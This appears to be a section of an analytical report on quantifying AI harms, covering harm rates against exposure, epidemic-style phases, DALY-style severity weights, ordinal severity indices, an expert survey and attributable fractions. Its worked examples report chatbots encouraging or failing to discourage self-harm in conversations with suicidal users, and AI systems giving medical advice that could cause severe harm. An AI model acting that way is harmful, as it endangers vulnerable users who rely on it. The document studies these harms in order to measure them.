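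That result is less reliable than it looks. The incident index combines database entries and lawsuits with accounts that companies banned and content they reported, and some of those bans and reports prevented harm. The usage index includes how much text models process, which newer models inflate by reasoning at length before they answer.

Trout and colleagues tested the result by leaving out one source at a time, and the 2025 ratio stayed between 11% and 31% of its 2023 level. When they left out both the database and the lawsuits, the ratio rose sharply, partly because the company data for 2023 were incomplete. In the only comparison within a single company, OpenAI's moderation figures grew 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 and its daily messages grew 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by only about an eighth.

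Trout and colleagues call their conclusion directional rather than definitive, which seems right. Use of AI has grown faster than recorded harm, but they suspect that under-reporting is growing as AI becomes routine. That alone would lower the ratio of recorded harm to use.

### From a question to a trajectory

Mengesha and colleagues avoid a single rate for all of AI. Their method takes one narrow question at a time and compares two periods. They build each question from four parts:

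- **Subject:** who or what is at risk.
- **Opportunity:** what exposes the subject to the harm.
- **Risk event:** the harm to be counted.
- **Timeframe:** the period of observation.

The benefits agency from the earlier sections might ask how many of the households that receive a benefit (subject) and whose claims the model checks (opportunity) wrongly lose at least one payment (risk event) per calendar year (timeframe). If the risk event were each missed payment instead, the same faulty month would give a count of 270 rather than 100. Either risk event fits the format, but the analyst has to write down which one they chose.

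The analyst then estimates harm and exposure separately for each period, using the best evidence available. At tier 1, an authoritative source gives the number directly, as mandatory crash reports do. At tier 2, the analyst combines partial sources, such as user numbers and a published percentage. At tier 3, experts give a plausible range. If the top of that range is more than 100 times the bottom, or the experts cannot agree, the analyst abstains (tier 4). The analyst rates confidence in the whole result by its weakest estimate.

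Incident databases provide only a minimum count, because the true number of harms can't be lower than the number already on record. A language model searches the databases for entries that match the question and estimates how many harms each entry describes.

Dividing harm by exposure gives the rate, and the directions of the rate and of exposure give one of four trajectories. In the table, the agency starts from 100 wrongly stopped payments in 50,000 decisions, a rate of 0.2%, and the figures for the following year are invented:

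| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Next year at the agency | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Up | Up | 300 in 100,000 (0.3%) | Investigate urgently, perhaps regulate |
| Mitigating | Up | Down | 150 in 100,000 (0.15%) | Keep monitoring |
| Concentrating | Down | Up | 75 in 25,000 (0.3%) | Protect those still exposed |
| Receding | Down | Down | 25 in 25,000 (0.1%) | Continue the present approach |

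The total rises in the mitigating case and falls in the concentrating case, so someone who looked only at the count would misjudge which year was more worrying.

### Chatbots and self-harm

The main worked example concerns conversations in which US users seek support from an AI chatbot over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. It compares how many of these conversations in calendar years 2024 and 2025 had the chatbot encourage such thoughts or acts, or fail to discourage them.

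No company publishes that number, so Mengesha and colleagues assembled a tier 2 estimate, mostly from figures for ChatGPT. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, 300 million a year later and 850 million in December 2025. About 18% of them were in the United States. Over the period, ChatGPT received between 60% and 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots. Dividing ChatGPT's US users by that share gives about 34 million US weekly users of all chatbots in January 2024 and 243 million in December 2025.

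OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of users active in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. For January 2024, that rate gives about 51,000 such conversations a week. Adding up the months gives roughly 4 million in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

Mengesha and colleagues used OpenAI's ratings of successive models to estimate how many of these conversations went badly. They assumed that 60% of responses were undesirable from January 2024 to July 2025, 20% in August and September 2025, and 8% from October. This yields 2.4 million harmful conversations in 2024 and 4 million in 2025.

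The rate therefore fell from 2.4 ÷ 4 = 60% to 4 ÷ 12 = 33%. Harm grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposure by a factor of 3, so harm per conversation fell to 1.7 ÷ 3, or about 0.56, of its earlier value. (The paper prints this division upside down, as "3/1.7", but its answer of 0.55 is close to correct.) The trajectory is mitigating because the rate fell as exposure rose.

The incident databases give a very different impression:

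| Measure | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database: matching entries | 2 | 12 | 6-fold rise |
| AI Incident Database: harms in those entries | 2 | 10,014 to 110,025 | At least 5,000-fold rise |
| OECD monitor: matching entries | 8 | 77 | Nearly 10-fold rise |
| OECD monitor: individual cases after removing duplicates and general stories | 1 | 3 | 3-fold rise |
| Estimated harmful conversations | 2.4 million | 4 million | 1.7-fold rise |
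| Estimated harmful share of relevant conversations | 60% | 33% | 44% fall |

Two entries account for nearly all of the 5,000-fold rise. One covers an assessment of chatbot characters that appeared to promote self-harm and other harms. The other covers OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. These users are the exposed population, which belongs in the denominator of a rate. The statement does not show that ChatGPT answered them badly, yet the numerator seems to include them as people harmed.

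Mengesha and colleagues describe the database counts as unrepresentative but consistent with the direction of their estimate. Even the claim of consistency is generous, because their own search procedure requires abstaining when either year has fewer than three full matches, and the AI Incident Database had two for 2024.

The larger estimates have weaknesses too. They apply ChatGPT's figures to every other chatbot, including companion apps that are popular with teenagers and designed to agree with their users. They also apply a percentage published in October 2025 to all of both years. That percentage covers explicit signs of planning or intent, which is narrower than seeking support over suicidal thoughts. The estimates count one relevant conversation per affected user per week, even if someone returns to the subject every night.

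The 60% is the most doubtful number. OpenAI chose its test conversations because they were likely to draw bad responses, and it warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary use. The figure therefore does not show that chatbots mishandled 60% of all such conversations in 2024. If the true shares were a tenth as high in both years, the number of harmful conversations would have risen from 240,000 to 400,000, and the rate would have fallen from 6% to 3.3%. The count would still rise and the rate would still fall, provided that the tests exaggerated by the same factor each year.

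That proviso matters because the estimated harm is the estimated exposure multiplied by the assumed share of bad responses. User numbers affect how much each month counts, but the fall in the rate comes entirely from the ratings. The assumed share drops from 60% to 8%, a reduction of 87%. When clinicians compared responses from the new model with those from GPT-4o, an earlier ChatGPT model, they found 52% fewer undesirable ones. A 52% reduction would put the share at the end of 2025 at about 29% instead of 8%, so the rate would still have fallen, but by much less.

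Mengesha and colleagues express some of this doubt as probabilities. They give each estimate an uncertainty factor, 2 for harm and 1.5 for exposure. A factor of 2 means that the true value has a 95% chance of lying between half and double the estimate. They then draw many random sets of values for the four estimates (harm and exposure in each year) and classify each set, treating a change of less than about 5% as flat. They report that 58.6% of the sets were mitigating, 31.6% unclassifiable and 9.8% escalating.

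The method labels 31.6% unclassifiable, even though very few draws are flat, because it deliberately penalises mixed evidence. With these inputs, the rate falls in about 82% of draws and rises in about 14%. The method subtracts the smaller share from the larger to measure how certain the direction is, which leaves about 68%. It divides that 68% between mitigating and escalating in proportion to their draws, and labels the rest unclassifiable. The uncertainty factors are rough judgements, so the decimal places suggest more precision than the method has.

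The answer is firmer for self-driving cars, where the data are better. US regulators recorded 537 crashes in 2024 and 1,021 in 2025, but estimated mileage grew from 57 million to 187 million, so crashes per million miles fell from about 9.4 to 5.4. The method yields a 91% probability that the trend is "mitigating".

The other three worked cases, on AI-assisted cyberattacks against large financial firms, wrongful arrests after facial recognition errors, and deepfake investment scams, cannot be classified. Attackers do not report their failed attempts, so nobody knows how many attacks are attempted. Victims often do not report either. US surveys from 2005 to 2017 suggest that only about 4.8% of victims of mass-market fraud complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private complaints service. Leaving three of the five cases unclassified may disappoint a regulator, but it shows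 what data somebody would have to collect.

### Phases borrowed from epidemics

Health agencies often have to act on incomplete case counts, so during the COVID-19 pandemic they sorted the situation into phases and matched measures to each. Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, adapt this to AI. Their companion study defines six phases for a type of incident:

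1. **No evidenced occurrence:** nobody has recorded a case, which does not prove that none has happened.
2. **Rare occurrence:** cases appear now and then.
3. **Rapid expansion and unmitigated:** incidents grow faster than use, without effective controls.
4. **Endemic and unmitigated:** the rate settles at a persistently high level.
5. **Endemic and mitigated:** incidents continue, but controls have made them less frequent and less severe.
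6. **Rare and mitigated:** incidents are few and mild relative to use.

A type of incident can also move back to an earlier phase if a safeguard stops working. To assign a phase, the method corrects the incident count for late reports, divides it by a measure of exposure where one exists, and adjusts for media attention where necessary. The phase then depends on whether the resulting figure is high or low for that type of incident, and whether it is rising.

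Self-driving cars allow a rare test of this approach because California requires companies to report collisions. Abraham and colleagues applied the phase rules separately to the AI Incident Database and the state's collision reports, then compared the resulting phases over 85 months. The phases matched in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance. Cohen's kappa, a score on which 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, was (15.3 − 9.7) ÷ (100 − 9.7) = 0.062.

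Sparse data explain part of this failure. In 46 of the months, the database had no incidents, so the rules assigned "no evidenced occurrence". The state's reports never received that phase, so those months could not match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed about a third of the time, but the database's phase still gave almost no information about the official one. A regulator who relied on news reports would have missed most of the changes visible in the mandatory data.

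Abraham and colleagues then read the incident reports, using what they knew of the industry. They could identify when the company Cruise began to expand in California in 2022 and when it stopped after an accident in October 2023, both of which mattered to the risk on the roads. This supports their view that the phases are for "structuring expert judgment, not replacing it". But they did the reading in the same study that compared the two sets of data, so it was not a blind test, and an independent panel might do worse.

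Their other case, deepfakes, has no official record to check against. They find a lasting rise from March 2022, after adjusting for media attention and for the popularity of deepfake software on the code-sharing site GitHub. The rise appears under many settings, but labelling the period after it takes judgement, and a regulator might respond quite differently depending on the label. The six-phase rules classify that period as endemic and mitigated, but Abraham and colleagues call it unmitigated in their main text because no outside measure had been shown to reduce the risk at a structural level.

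### Rates and totals

The rate of harm can fall while the total grows. According to the self-harm estimates, chatbots became safer per conversation while the number of harmful conversations rose by 1.6 million. Someone choosing a chatbot would want the rate, but a crisis service deciding how many staff to hire needs the total.

Annual totals can also hide a change of direction. Under the same assumptions, there were about 31,000 harmful conversations a week in January 2024 (34 million users × 0.15% × 60%) and about 29,000 in December 2025 (243 million × 0.15% × 8%). Between those dates, the weekly number rose far above both figures and then fell as newer models arrived, but the annual totals show only an increase.

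A rate also treats every event as separate and equal, a limit that better data would not remove. Unless the analyst weighs severity and duration, a clumsy reply to someone who recovers the next day counts the same as a conversation that contributes to a death. Some of the people whose suicides made the news had exchanged thousands of messages with a chatbot. Splitting that history into separate conversations loses whatever built up from one to the next.

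Separate error rates for the benefits agency and the housing office don't show whether both offices wrongly refused the same family.

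## Weighing harms by severity and duration

Public health researchers faced the same problem decades ago, because counting illnesses gives a mild cold the same weight as a fatal stroke. Many now measure both in **disability-adjusted life years (DALYs)**. One DALY is one year of healthy life lost to early death or ill health. The total for a population is the **burden** of a disease, which depends on how many people have it, how badly and for how long. The best-known study using this method is the Global Burden of Disease Study, which began in the early 1990s. Its 2023 edition, reported in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (Hay, Ong and colleagues, 2025), covered 204 countries and territories.

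### Deaths and illness on one scale

The arithmetic is short, as von der Lippe, Devleesschauwer and colleagues (2020) explain in *Reflections on key methodological decisions in national burden of disease assessments*:

DALYs = years of life lost + years lived with disability

years of life lost = deaths × remaining life expectancy at the age of death

years lived with disability = new cases × severity weight × duration in years

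A **severity weight**, which health researchers call a disability weight, measures how bad a condition is while it lasts, from 0 (no loss) to 1 (total loss, equivalent to death). *Ethical Challenges in Using DALYs to Inform Health Interventions* (Campbell, 2025) gives examples from earlier editions of the global study. With an ideal lifespan of 86.6 years, a death at age 20 counts as 66.6 disability-adjusted life years (DALYs). Tuberculosis has a weight of 0.331, or 0.399 if the patient also has HIV, so ten years of it counts as 3.31 or 3.99 DALYs. One death at 20 therefore counts as much as about 20 people each living with tuberculosis, without HIV, for ten years.

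Researchers have to choose the lifespan against which they count the years lost to a death. The global study uses the same ideal lifespan for everybody, while Scotland, Austria and Estonia have used their own national life tables. An older method sets a fixed age such as 75, so a death at 80 counts as no years lost. A national table suits a study of one country, but in a comparison between countries it makes a death count for less where people already die young.

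### Where the weights come from

In 1996, a panel of ten health experts judged 483 states of health to produce the first large set of weights. Critics objected that the panel was too small and specialised, and the global study later used answers from more than 60,000 members of the public in many countries.

To weigh a condition's severity, researchers can ask people to mark it on a line from 0 to 100, or to say how much of their life they would give up to be rid of it. If someone would accept nine healthy years in place of ten with the condition, the implied weight is 0.1. Researchers can also ask how many cases of one condition matter as much as a given number of another. For recent editions of the global study, they mostly gave respondents short descriptions of two people and asked which person is healthier. They used the answers to rank the conditions, then used questions comparing two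 health programmes to place each condition between 0 and 1.

The answers depend on the method and the wording. Many studies have found higher valuations with the marked line than with the trade-off questions. The name of a disease can also affect people's answers, so the global study describes moderate depression by symptoms such as constant sadness and bad sleep, without naming it.

Giving a condition a single weight also means assuming a mix of mild and severe cases. The global study has weighted mild, moderate and severe depression at 0.145, 0.396 and 0.658. If 70 of 100 cases are mild, 20 moderate and 10 severe, the average weight is 0.25. If the split is 40, 40 and 20, the average is 0.35, and the same number of cases produces a 41% larger burden. The global study takes its mix largely from surveys in the United States and Australia and applies it everywhere because better data are lacking.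 AI assessors who give "psychological harm" a single weight would be making the same kind of assumption.

Early editions also discounted future years, generally by 3% a year, and gave the most weight to years lived at around age 25. The 2010 edition dropped both adjustments to make DALYs simpler, after long criticism of the value judgements behind them. Discounting affects deaths of young people much more than short illnesses. With continuous discounting at 3%, the 66.6 years lost by a death at 20 shrink to about 29, whereas a five-year illness still counts as 4.6 years. Many national studies still discount or use age weights, so two published burden estimates may not be comparable.

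### Ten thousand errors and fifty lasting cases

Suppose that an AI system makes 10,000 errors, each of which causes someone a small loss (weight 0.01) for one day. A second system causes 50 cases of a more serious condition (weight 0.2) that lasts five years. "Weighted years" is a safer name than DALYs for the results, since some of the losses may have nothing to do with health:

10,000 × 0.01 × 1/365 = 0.27 weighted years

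50 × 0.2 × 5 = 50 weighted years

By count, the first system is 200 times worse. By burden, the second is about 180 times worse. These inputs are invented, so it is worth checking how far they can move before the ranking reverses:

| Change to the example | 10,000 errors | 50 lasting cases | Larger burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 50 | Cases |
| Each error has the maximum weight of 1 | 27 | 50 | Cases |
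| The effect of each error lasts a year | 100 | 50 | Errors |
| Errors have weight 0.05 and last 30 days; cases have weight 0.1 | 41 | 25 | Errors |
| Each case lasts one week | 0.27 | 0.19 | Errors |

Even at the maximum weight, the one-day errors come to only 27 weighted years, so no choice of weight can make them overtake the lasting cases. Longer-lasting effects could do so without any change in weight. The two burdens are equal if the effect of each error lasts six months, which is a plausible wait for a stopped benefit payment to resume. In a case like this, an assessor would do better to find out how long the losses last than to argue over whether the weight is 0.01 or 0.02.

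The choice of weight matters more for diffuse harms. If ten million people use a chatbot that leaves each of them very slightly worse off for a year, a weight of 0.001 gives 10,000 weighted years and a weight of 0.0001 gives 1,000. Survey respondents probably could not tell those two weights apart, or tell either from zero.

### The precedent of gambling

Researchers in Australia and New Zealand ran into this difficulty when they applied the method to gambling. Gambling harms people mainly through lost money and, to a lesser extent, lost time, so it resembles many AI harms more than an infection does. Browne, Rawat and colleagues (2020) review the work in *A framework for indirect elicitation of the public health impact of gambling*.

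The researchers used a standard questionnaire that sorts gamblers into low-risk, moderate-risk and problem groups. They wrote short descriptions of life in each group from gamblers' reports, then asked experts and members of the public to compare these with other conditions and to say how much life they would trade to avoid them. In Australia the resulting weights were 0.14, 0.29 and 0.46, fairly close to those for the three milder levels of alcohol use disorder (0.12, 0.24 and 0.37). Most of the total harm fell on low- and moderate-risk gamblers because they far outnumber problem gamblers.

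Critics doubted that people in the low-risk group were suffering at all. According to Browne and colleagues, Paul Delfabbro and Daniel King argued that a mild "harm" such as smaller savings may simply be the cost of an enjoyable hobby, and that gamblers may blame gambling for problems with other causes. The review *Is there a health inequality in gambling related harms?* adds that Delfabbro and King scaled harms by severity and found only low to medium severity among low- and moderate-risk gamblers.

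Browne and colleagues replied that the descriptions used neutral language, and that the people judging them were free to ignore anything they thought trivial. Experts and the public had also broadly agreed. But Browne and colleagues accepted that the studies had left out any benefits of gambling and had not separated its effects from those of other conditions. The second gap is serious because, by one US estimate, 73% of people with a gambling problem also had an alcohol use disorder.

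In *Benchmarking gambling screens to health-state utility*, Browne, Russell and colleagues (2022) compared the health of gamblers with gambling problems to that of similar gamblers without them, instead of asking people to imagine having a gambling problem. They surveyed 2,603 Australians who had gambled in the past year and scored each one's health from answers about pain, mood, energy and daily life. They weighted the sample so that the two groups resembled each other in age, income and other risk factors, and adjusted for drinking, smoking, drug use and mental illness.

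The losses came out far smaller. The table multiplies both sets of figures by each group's share of the Australian population in 2015, as reported in *A mapping review of research on gambling harm in three regulatory environments*:

| Group | Share of population | Weight from descriptions | Weighted years per 10,000 people | Loss in gamblers' own scores | Weighted years per 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
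| Problem | 1.1% | 0.46 | 51 | 0.099 | 11 |
| Moderate-risk | 2.6% | 0.29 | 75 | 0.051 | 13 |
| Low-risk | 4.2% | 0.14 | 59 | 0.005 | 2 |
| **Total** | | | **185** | | **26** |

The second total is a seventh of the first. The critics were largely right about the low-risk group, whose loss was not statistically significant. But they were wrong if they thought the burden lay almost entirely with problem gamblers. Browne and colleagues estimated from their own population data that about two-thirds of the burden fell outside the most severe category, and the figure is 59% using the 2015 shares.

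The truth may lie between the two totals. People reading a description probably compare it with perfect health, which few real people have. Even the gamblers without problems in the 2022 survey scored only about 0.80. But the adjustments may remove too much, because if gambling drove someone to drink, adjusting for drinking hides part of the harm from gambling. Without these adjustments, the loss for problem gamblers rises from 0.099 to 0.137, still much less than 0.46.

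Researchers could study dependence on chatbots in the same two ways, by asking the public to judge descriptions of it and by comparing heavy users' health with that of similar people who use chatbots less. It is unclear whether anyone has published an estimate of this kind of burden for AI. Several recent studies rank or rate the severity of AI harms without estimating how many years people lose.

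### Ranking without numerical weights

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025) argue in *AI Harmonics* that precise severity scores for AI harms are often arbitrary. They point out that curators of the AI Incident Database often rate the same incident differently because the facts are incomplete. People may still agree that one harm is worse than another, so their framework uses only ordered levels, such as minor, moderate and severe.

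It then calculates a score called AIH for each category of harm. An analyst counts the incidents at each level and adds up the shares from the lowest level to the highest. Plotting these running totals against the rank of each level gives a curve, and AIH is the area under it. A higher score means more of the incidents are at the severe end. In a public archive of AI controversies, political and physical harms scored highest. Vei and colleagues report that the order of the categories remained stable when they changed the number of annotations or added noise.

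A ranking like this doesn't require deciding how many leaked medical files equal, say, one broken leg, but it still gives severity a numerical weight. Vei and colleagues note that AIH is a linear transformation of an older measure that averages the ranks, and an average of ranks treats every step between levels as equal. For example, 100 incidents on a five-level scale have an average rank of 1.04 if 99 are at level 1 and one is at level 5, but also if 96 are at level 1 and four are at level 2. One catastrophe therefore counts the same as four incidents that are slightly worse than negligible, a weighting that not many people would choose.

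The AIH score also leaves out duration and the number of people affected. An agency could use it to decide which category to look at first, but not whether a safeguard is worth its cost.

A single ranking cannot handle several ratings of the same incident either. The MIT AI Incident Tracker rates harms as direct, indirect or inferred, and *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) extends the method to all three at once. The paper uses 1,498 incidents, each with 30 ratings (ten categories of harm in three forms).

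The extension builds on the Lorenz curve, which economists use to show how unequally a population shares its income. A Lorenz zonoid does the same for several quantities together. In one example, five items have the values (1, 4), (2, 3), (4, 5), (5, 8) and (7, 9), with totals of 19 and 29. The last two items make up 2/5 of the group, 12/19 of the first total and 17/29 of the second. Those three fractions are the coordinates of a point. Plotting a point for every subset and wrapping a surface round the points gives the zonoid. The shape gets fatter as the items become more unequal. Giudici and colleagues summarise the inequality with two versions of the Gini index, one based on distances between items and the other on volume.

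For the AI data, the "items" are the five severity levels, and the values are how many incidents have a direct, indirect or inferred rating at each level. Environmental harm came first on both indices:

| Category of harm | AIH, direct ratings | Distance index | Volume index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious content | 0.359 | 0.359 | 0.499 |
| Financial | 0.306 | 0.391 | 0.542 |
| Physical | 0.273 | 0.438 | 0.626 |
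| Infrastructure | 0.251 | 0.459 | 0.656 |
| Environmental | 0.250 | 0.461 | 0.658 |

The new indices almost reverse the old ranking. Across all ten categories, the order on the volume index is the exact reverse of the order on direct AIH. This happens because the indices measure how unevenly incidents are spread over the rating levels, regardless of which levels they are at. Almost every incident has the lowest rating for environmental harm, presumably because most had little to do with the environment. The distance index would be 0.462 whether every rating were at the lowest level or every rating were catastrophic.

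Giudici and colleagues warn that a high value does not mean greater severity, more victims or more importance to society, but they still suggest that the top categories may deserve a closer look in setting priorities. That advice seems wrong on these data, because an agency that followed it would start with the harms almost always rated negligible in the tracker. AIH rankings are also unstable. Physical harm ranked near the top in the first study but seventh of ten on direct ratings in the second, which used a different archive and different categories.

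### A survey of 272 experts

A ranking based on incident archives can include only harms that have already happened. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses expert judgment to assess harms that may still occur. The researchers used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see one another's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. The study ran for three rounds from September to November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries.

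For each of 24 risks, experts divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity over the next five years. Written definitions fixed each level. "Substantial" meant, for example, 1 to 99 casualties or a loss of $1 million to $100 million, and "catastrophic" meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable damage to rights or democracy. These five risks had the highest average severity if governments and companies carried on as they were:

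| Risk | Average severity (1 to 5) | Chance of catastrophic harm |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

Experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophe. That number fell to five when they assumed that governments and companies would take practical, cost-effective precautions, but every risk stayed above 5%.

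The chances are more informative than the averages, which again treat the levels as evenly spaced. A risk that is certain to be substantial (level 3) averages 3, and so does a risk with equal chances of being negligible (level 1) and catastrophic (level 5). By the study's definitions, the first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second has an expected death toll of more than 500,000.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. The definitions may not match across types of harm, since a permanent worldwide dictatorship might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. The scale has a gap between $10 billion and $100 billion. The panel consisted of specialists in AI risk, who tend to give higher chances of extreme outcomes, rather than proven forecasters. Saeri and colleagues therefore describe the percentages as a summary of belief, not as measured frequencies.

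The scale may also underrate slow harms. Overreliance on AI and its unsafe use ranked 20th of 24 for severity, but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that worried them most. This may be because experts outside the specialism find the problem easy to picture, or because a gradual loss of skill or judgement is harder to fit into the scale's categories than a bomb or a cyberattack.

### Whose judgement, and which losses

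Someone has to choose the severity weights, and that choice can change which harm ranks as larger. In the hypothetical benefits agency, the 270 missed payments come to 22.5 household-years, and four households lost their homes. An official might give a missed payment a weight of 0.05 and a lost home a weight of 0.3 for two years. The payments then come to 1.1 weighted years and the homes to 2.4. If claimants give a missed payment a weight of 0.15, the payments total 3.4 and become the larger harm.

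Defenders of public surveys argue that the public lives with the policy, so its view of how bad a condition is should count. That is reasonable for a national health budget but less convincing when a harm falls on a small group whose lives most respondents cannot picture. Using scores from the people affected avoids this problem, but it does not always make a harm look bigger. In the gambling research, the people affected gave a lower figure than outsiders did. An assessor can calculate the burden with both sets of weights and see whether the decision changes.

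Some losses hardly register on a health scale. Campbell notes that the global study gave primary infertility, defined as trying to conceive for at least a year without success, a weight of 0.011. A year of it therefore counts as four lost days of healthy life, which seems far too little for people who badly want a child. The weight makes sense only as a measure of health. If an AI system wrongly removed someone from the electoral roll, that loss might score zero on the same scale.

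One reply is to define health more widely. The gambling researchers use the World Health Organization's definition, which includes mental and social well-being. This may work for debt or loneliness, but a lost vote is hard to count as a loss of health. Jenkins and Nericcio (2023), in *Evaluating Metrics for Impact Quantification*, prefer a scorecard based on the "capabilities approach" of Amartya Sen and Martha Nussbaum, which judges a life by what a person is able to do and be. An assessor picks the capabilities that matter for the system in question, such as bodily health or freedom of affiliation, and finds a measure for each.

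A scorecard can include harms to rights without treating them as illnesses. However, it may not settle a choice between a system that is better for health and one that is better for freedom. This limitation seems acceptable for most assessments, because any weight assigned to a lost vote would be little more than a guess.

The baseline is a further choice. DALYs measure the distance from ideal health, whereas harm depends on what would have happened otherwise. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) offer a formal definition in *Quantifying Harm*. Each outcome has a value to the person, and there is also a default value, the level that the person could reasonably expect. If an action causes a worse outcome than some alternative would have, then:

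harm = the lower of the default and the value of the alternative − the value of what happened

A negative result counts as zero. In the paper's example, a waiter can expect a 20% tip on a $100 bill, worth 0.2. Alice has only $5 and tips $1. Her tip is worth 0.01 and the most she could have given is worth 0.05, so the harm is 0.04. If she has $30 and tips $20, the waiter is not harmed, even though she could have tipped more.

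The choice of alternative matters as much as the default. For example, suppose a disease kills half of those who have it. One treatment cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, and another cures 80% and kills 20%. Either way, 80% survive. An earlier definition by Richens, Beard and Thompson compares each treatment with doing nothing. By that definition, the first treatment harms nobody and the second harms 10% of patients, since half of those it kills would have recovered untreated. Beckers and colleagues compare each treatment with every option. They count harm to 20% of patients from the second, and to 16% from the first, because four-fifths of the patients who die under the first would have lived under the second. They object that if doing nothing is the baseline, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Comparing an AI product only with having no product sets a similarly easy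 test for its developer.

### Summing harm across different people

Even with agreed weights and a fair baseline, adding up harms implies that enough small losses can outweigh a large one. If each trivial error has a weight of 0.01 and lasts one day, about 2.4 million of them equal one death at age 20. Many people would not accept that any number of trivial errors is as bad as a death.

The philosopher Alastair Norcross has shown that the refusal is harder to maintain than it looks, as Beckers and colleagues recount. Most people think that one early death is worse than five million headaches. They also think it is worse for five million people each to run a one-in-a-million risk of death than for one person to die. But people are willing to drive to a shop for headache tablets, which carries about that risk, so they seem to think the headaches are worse than the risk, even though their first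 two judgements together imply the opposite.

Beckers and colleagues reply that people are judging two different risks. In their view, people ignore the danger of a familiar drive and exaggerate the danger of something new, such as a poisonous gas, even when the odds are identical. If the calculation weights the probabilities as people do, the circle disappears. This explains the judgements well, but it gives a regulator no reason to copy them. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, many Americans drove instead of flying, and more of them died as a result.

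Campbell considers three reasons to minimise total DALYs and finds a problem with each. The first is that it makes particular people healthier. But when health agencies advised couples to delay pregnancy during the Zika epidemic, the healthy children born later were different children from those who would have been born ill, so no child's health improved. The second is that fewer DALYs bring the world closer to ideal health. On that view, helping an infertile couple have a child can do net harm, because the child will probably die before age 86.6 and so add DALYs. The third is that it maximises years of healthy life, but this goal makes adding people to the population a health benefit. These problems arise when a policy changes who is born, so an assessor adding up losses among a chatbot's present users can mostly rely on the first reason.

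The most important objection in practice is that the total doesn't show who bears the harm. Suppose a policy does one unit of harm to each of 1,000 people in a population of 100,000. The total is 1,000 whether the victims are random or all belong to one poor minority. Beckers and colleagues add a penalty to the total if the average harm in any group named in advance exceeds the population average by more than a set amount. If all 1,000 victims belong to a minority of 5,000, the average harm is 0.2 in that group and 0.01 overall. The gap is 0.19, so the penalty would apply if the set amount were 0.05.

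Somebody still has to choose the groups, the gap and the size of the penalty. If every available policy harms some group too much, all the policies incur the same penalty, and the choice between them depends only on the plain sum.

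## Working out how much of the harm is due to AI

If the benefits agency switched off its AI model, it would still make mistakes, because its staff would have to check claims some other way. The amount of harm due to the model therefore depends on what the model is compared with. Assessors usually choose one of three alternatives: no system, a human doing the same job, or a safer system.

### Choosing the comparison

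The agency's model wrongly stopped 100 payments in 50,000 decisions, and last year's version would have stopped 30. Suppose that staff checking the same claims by hand would have wrongly stopped 150:

| Alternative | Wrongly stopped under the alternative | Due to the current model |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0 | 100 |
| Staff check by hand | 150 | −50 |
| Last year's version | 30 | 70 |

Which figure to use depends on the decision. Someone deciding whether to check claims at all would compare using the model with doing no checks, and would also need to count the fraud that checks prevent. A manager choosing between the model and staff needs the −50. The developer should look at the 70, because a product can be better than the staff it replaces and still do harm that its maker could have avoided.

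The −50 is a net figure. Suppose 40 households would have had their payments stopped by either staff or the model. Then the model harmed 60 households that staff would not have harmed, while 110 others kept payments that staff would have stopped. The agency's error log lists the households whose payments stopped, but it can't list the 110, who don't know they avoided harm. An assessor who left them out might advise the agency to go back to a worse system. But the agency should publish the 60 as well as the −50, since those households lost money because of the change.

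The choice of comparison matters just as much in medicine. Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, built a test from 100 real cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, and added 1,000 variants. Panels of doctors rated 4,249 possible actions by how much good or harm each would do. In results updated in 2026, following an AI system's advice exactly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the system, while doing nothing could have caused it in 37%.

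In 1,000 such cases, the worst system would put 246 patients at risk of severe harm. That is 124 fewer than doing nothing, but 217 more than the best system. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a needed test. An omission leaves the patient no worse off than having no advice, so it counts as harm only if someone would otherwise have ordered the test.

Few of these patients would have received no care, so care from a doctor is a more realistic comparison. Wu and colleagues gave 101 generalist doctors six cases each and varied the help available. Doctors scored higher with access to the AI model GPT-5.4 than with only conventional resources, but still lower than many AI systems working alone. The score combines omissions and harmful recommendations, weighted by severity, so it ranks the options but doesn't show how many severe harms each would avoid.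 The study also used written cases and measured only the potential for harm.

### The attributable fraction

With a diffuse harm, nobody can sort the cases due to AI from the rest. Epidemiologists then estimate the **attributable fraction**, which is the share of a burden that would disappear if exposure fell to a stated comparison level. If that level is zero, and each person is either exposed or not, the formula is:

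attributable fraction = P(RR − 1) / [P(RR − 1) + 1]

P is the share of the population exposed. RR, the relative risk, is the risk of harm among exposed people divided by the risk among unexposed people. If 30% of adults use a chatbot (P = 0.3) and their risk of depression is 1.2 times that of other adults (RR = 1.2), the fraction is 0.06 / 1.06, or about 5.7%.

Suppose a population of one million adults has 300,000 users and 700,000 non-users, and that 12% of users and 10% of non-users become depressed. That gives 36,000 cases among users and 70,000 among non-users, or 106,000 in total. If users had the same risk as non-users, there would be 100,000 cases. The extra 6,000 cases are 5.7% of the 106,000.

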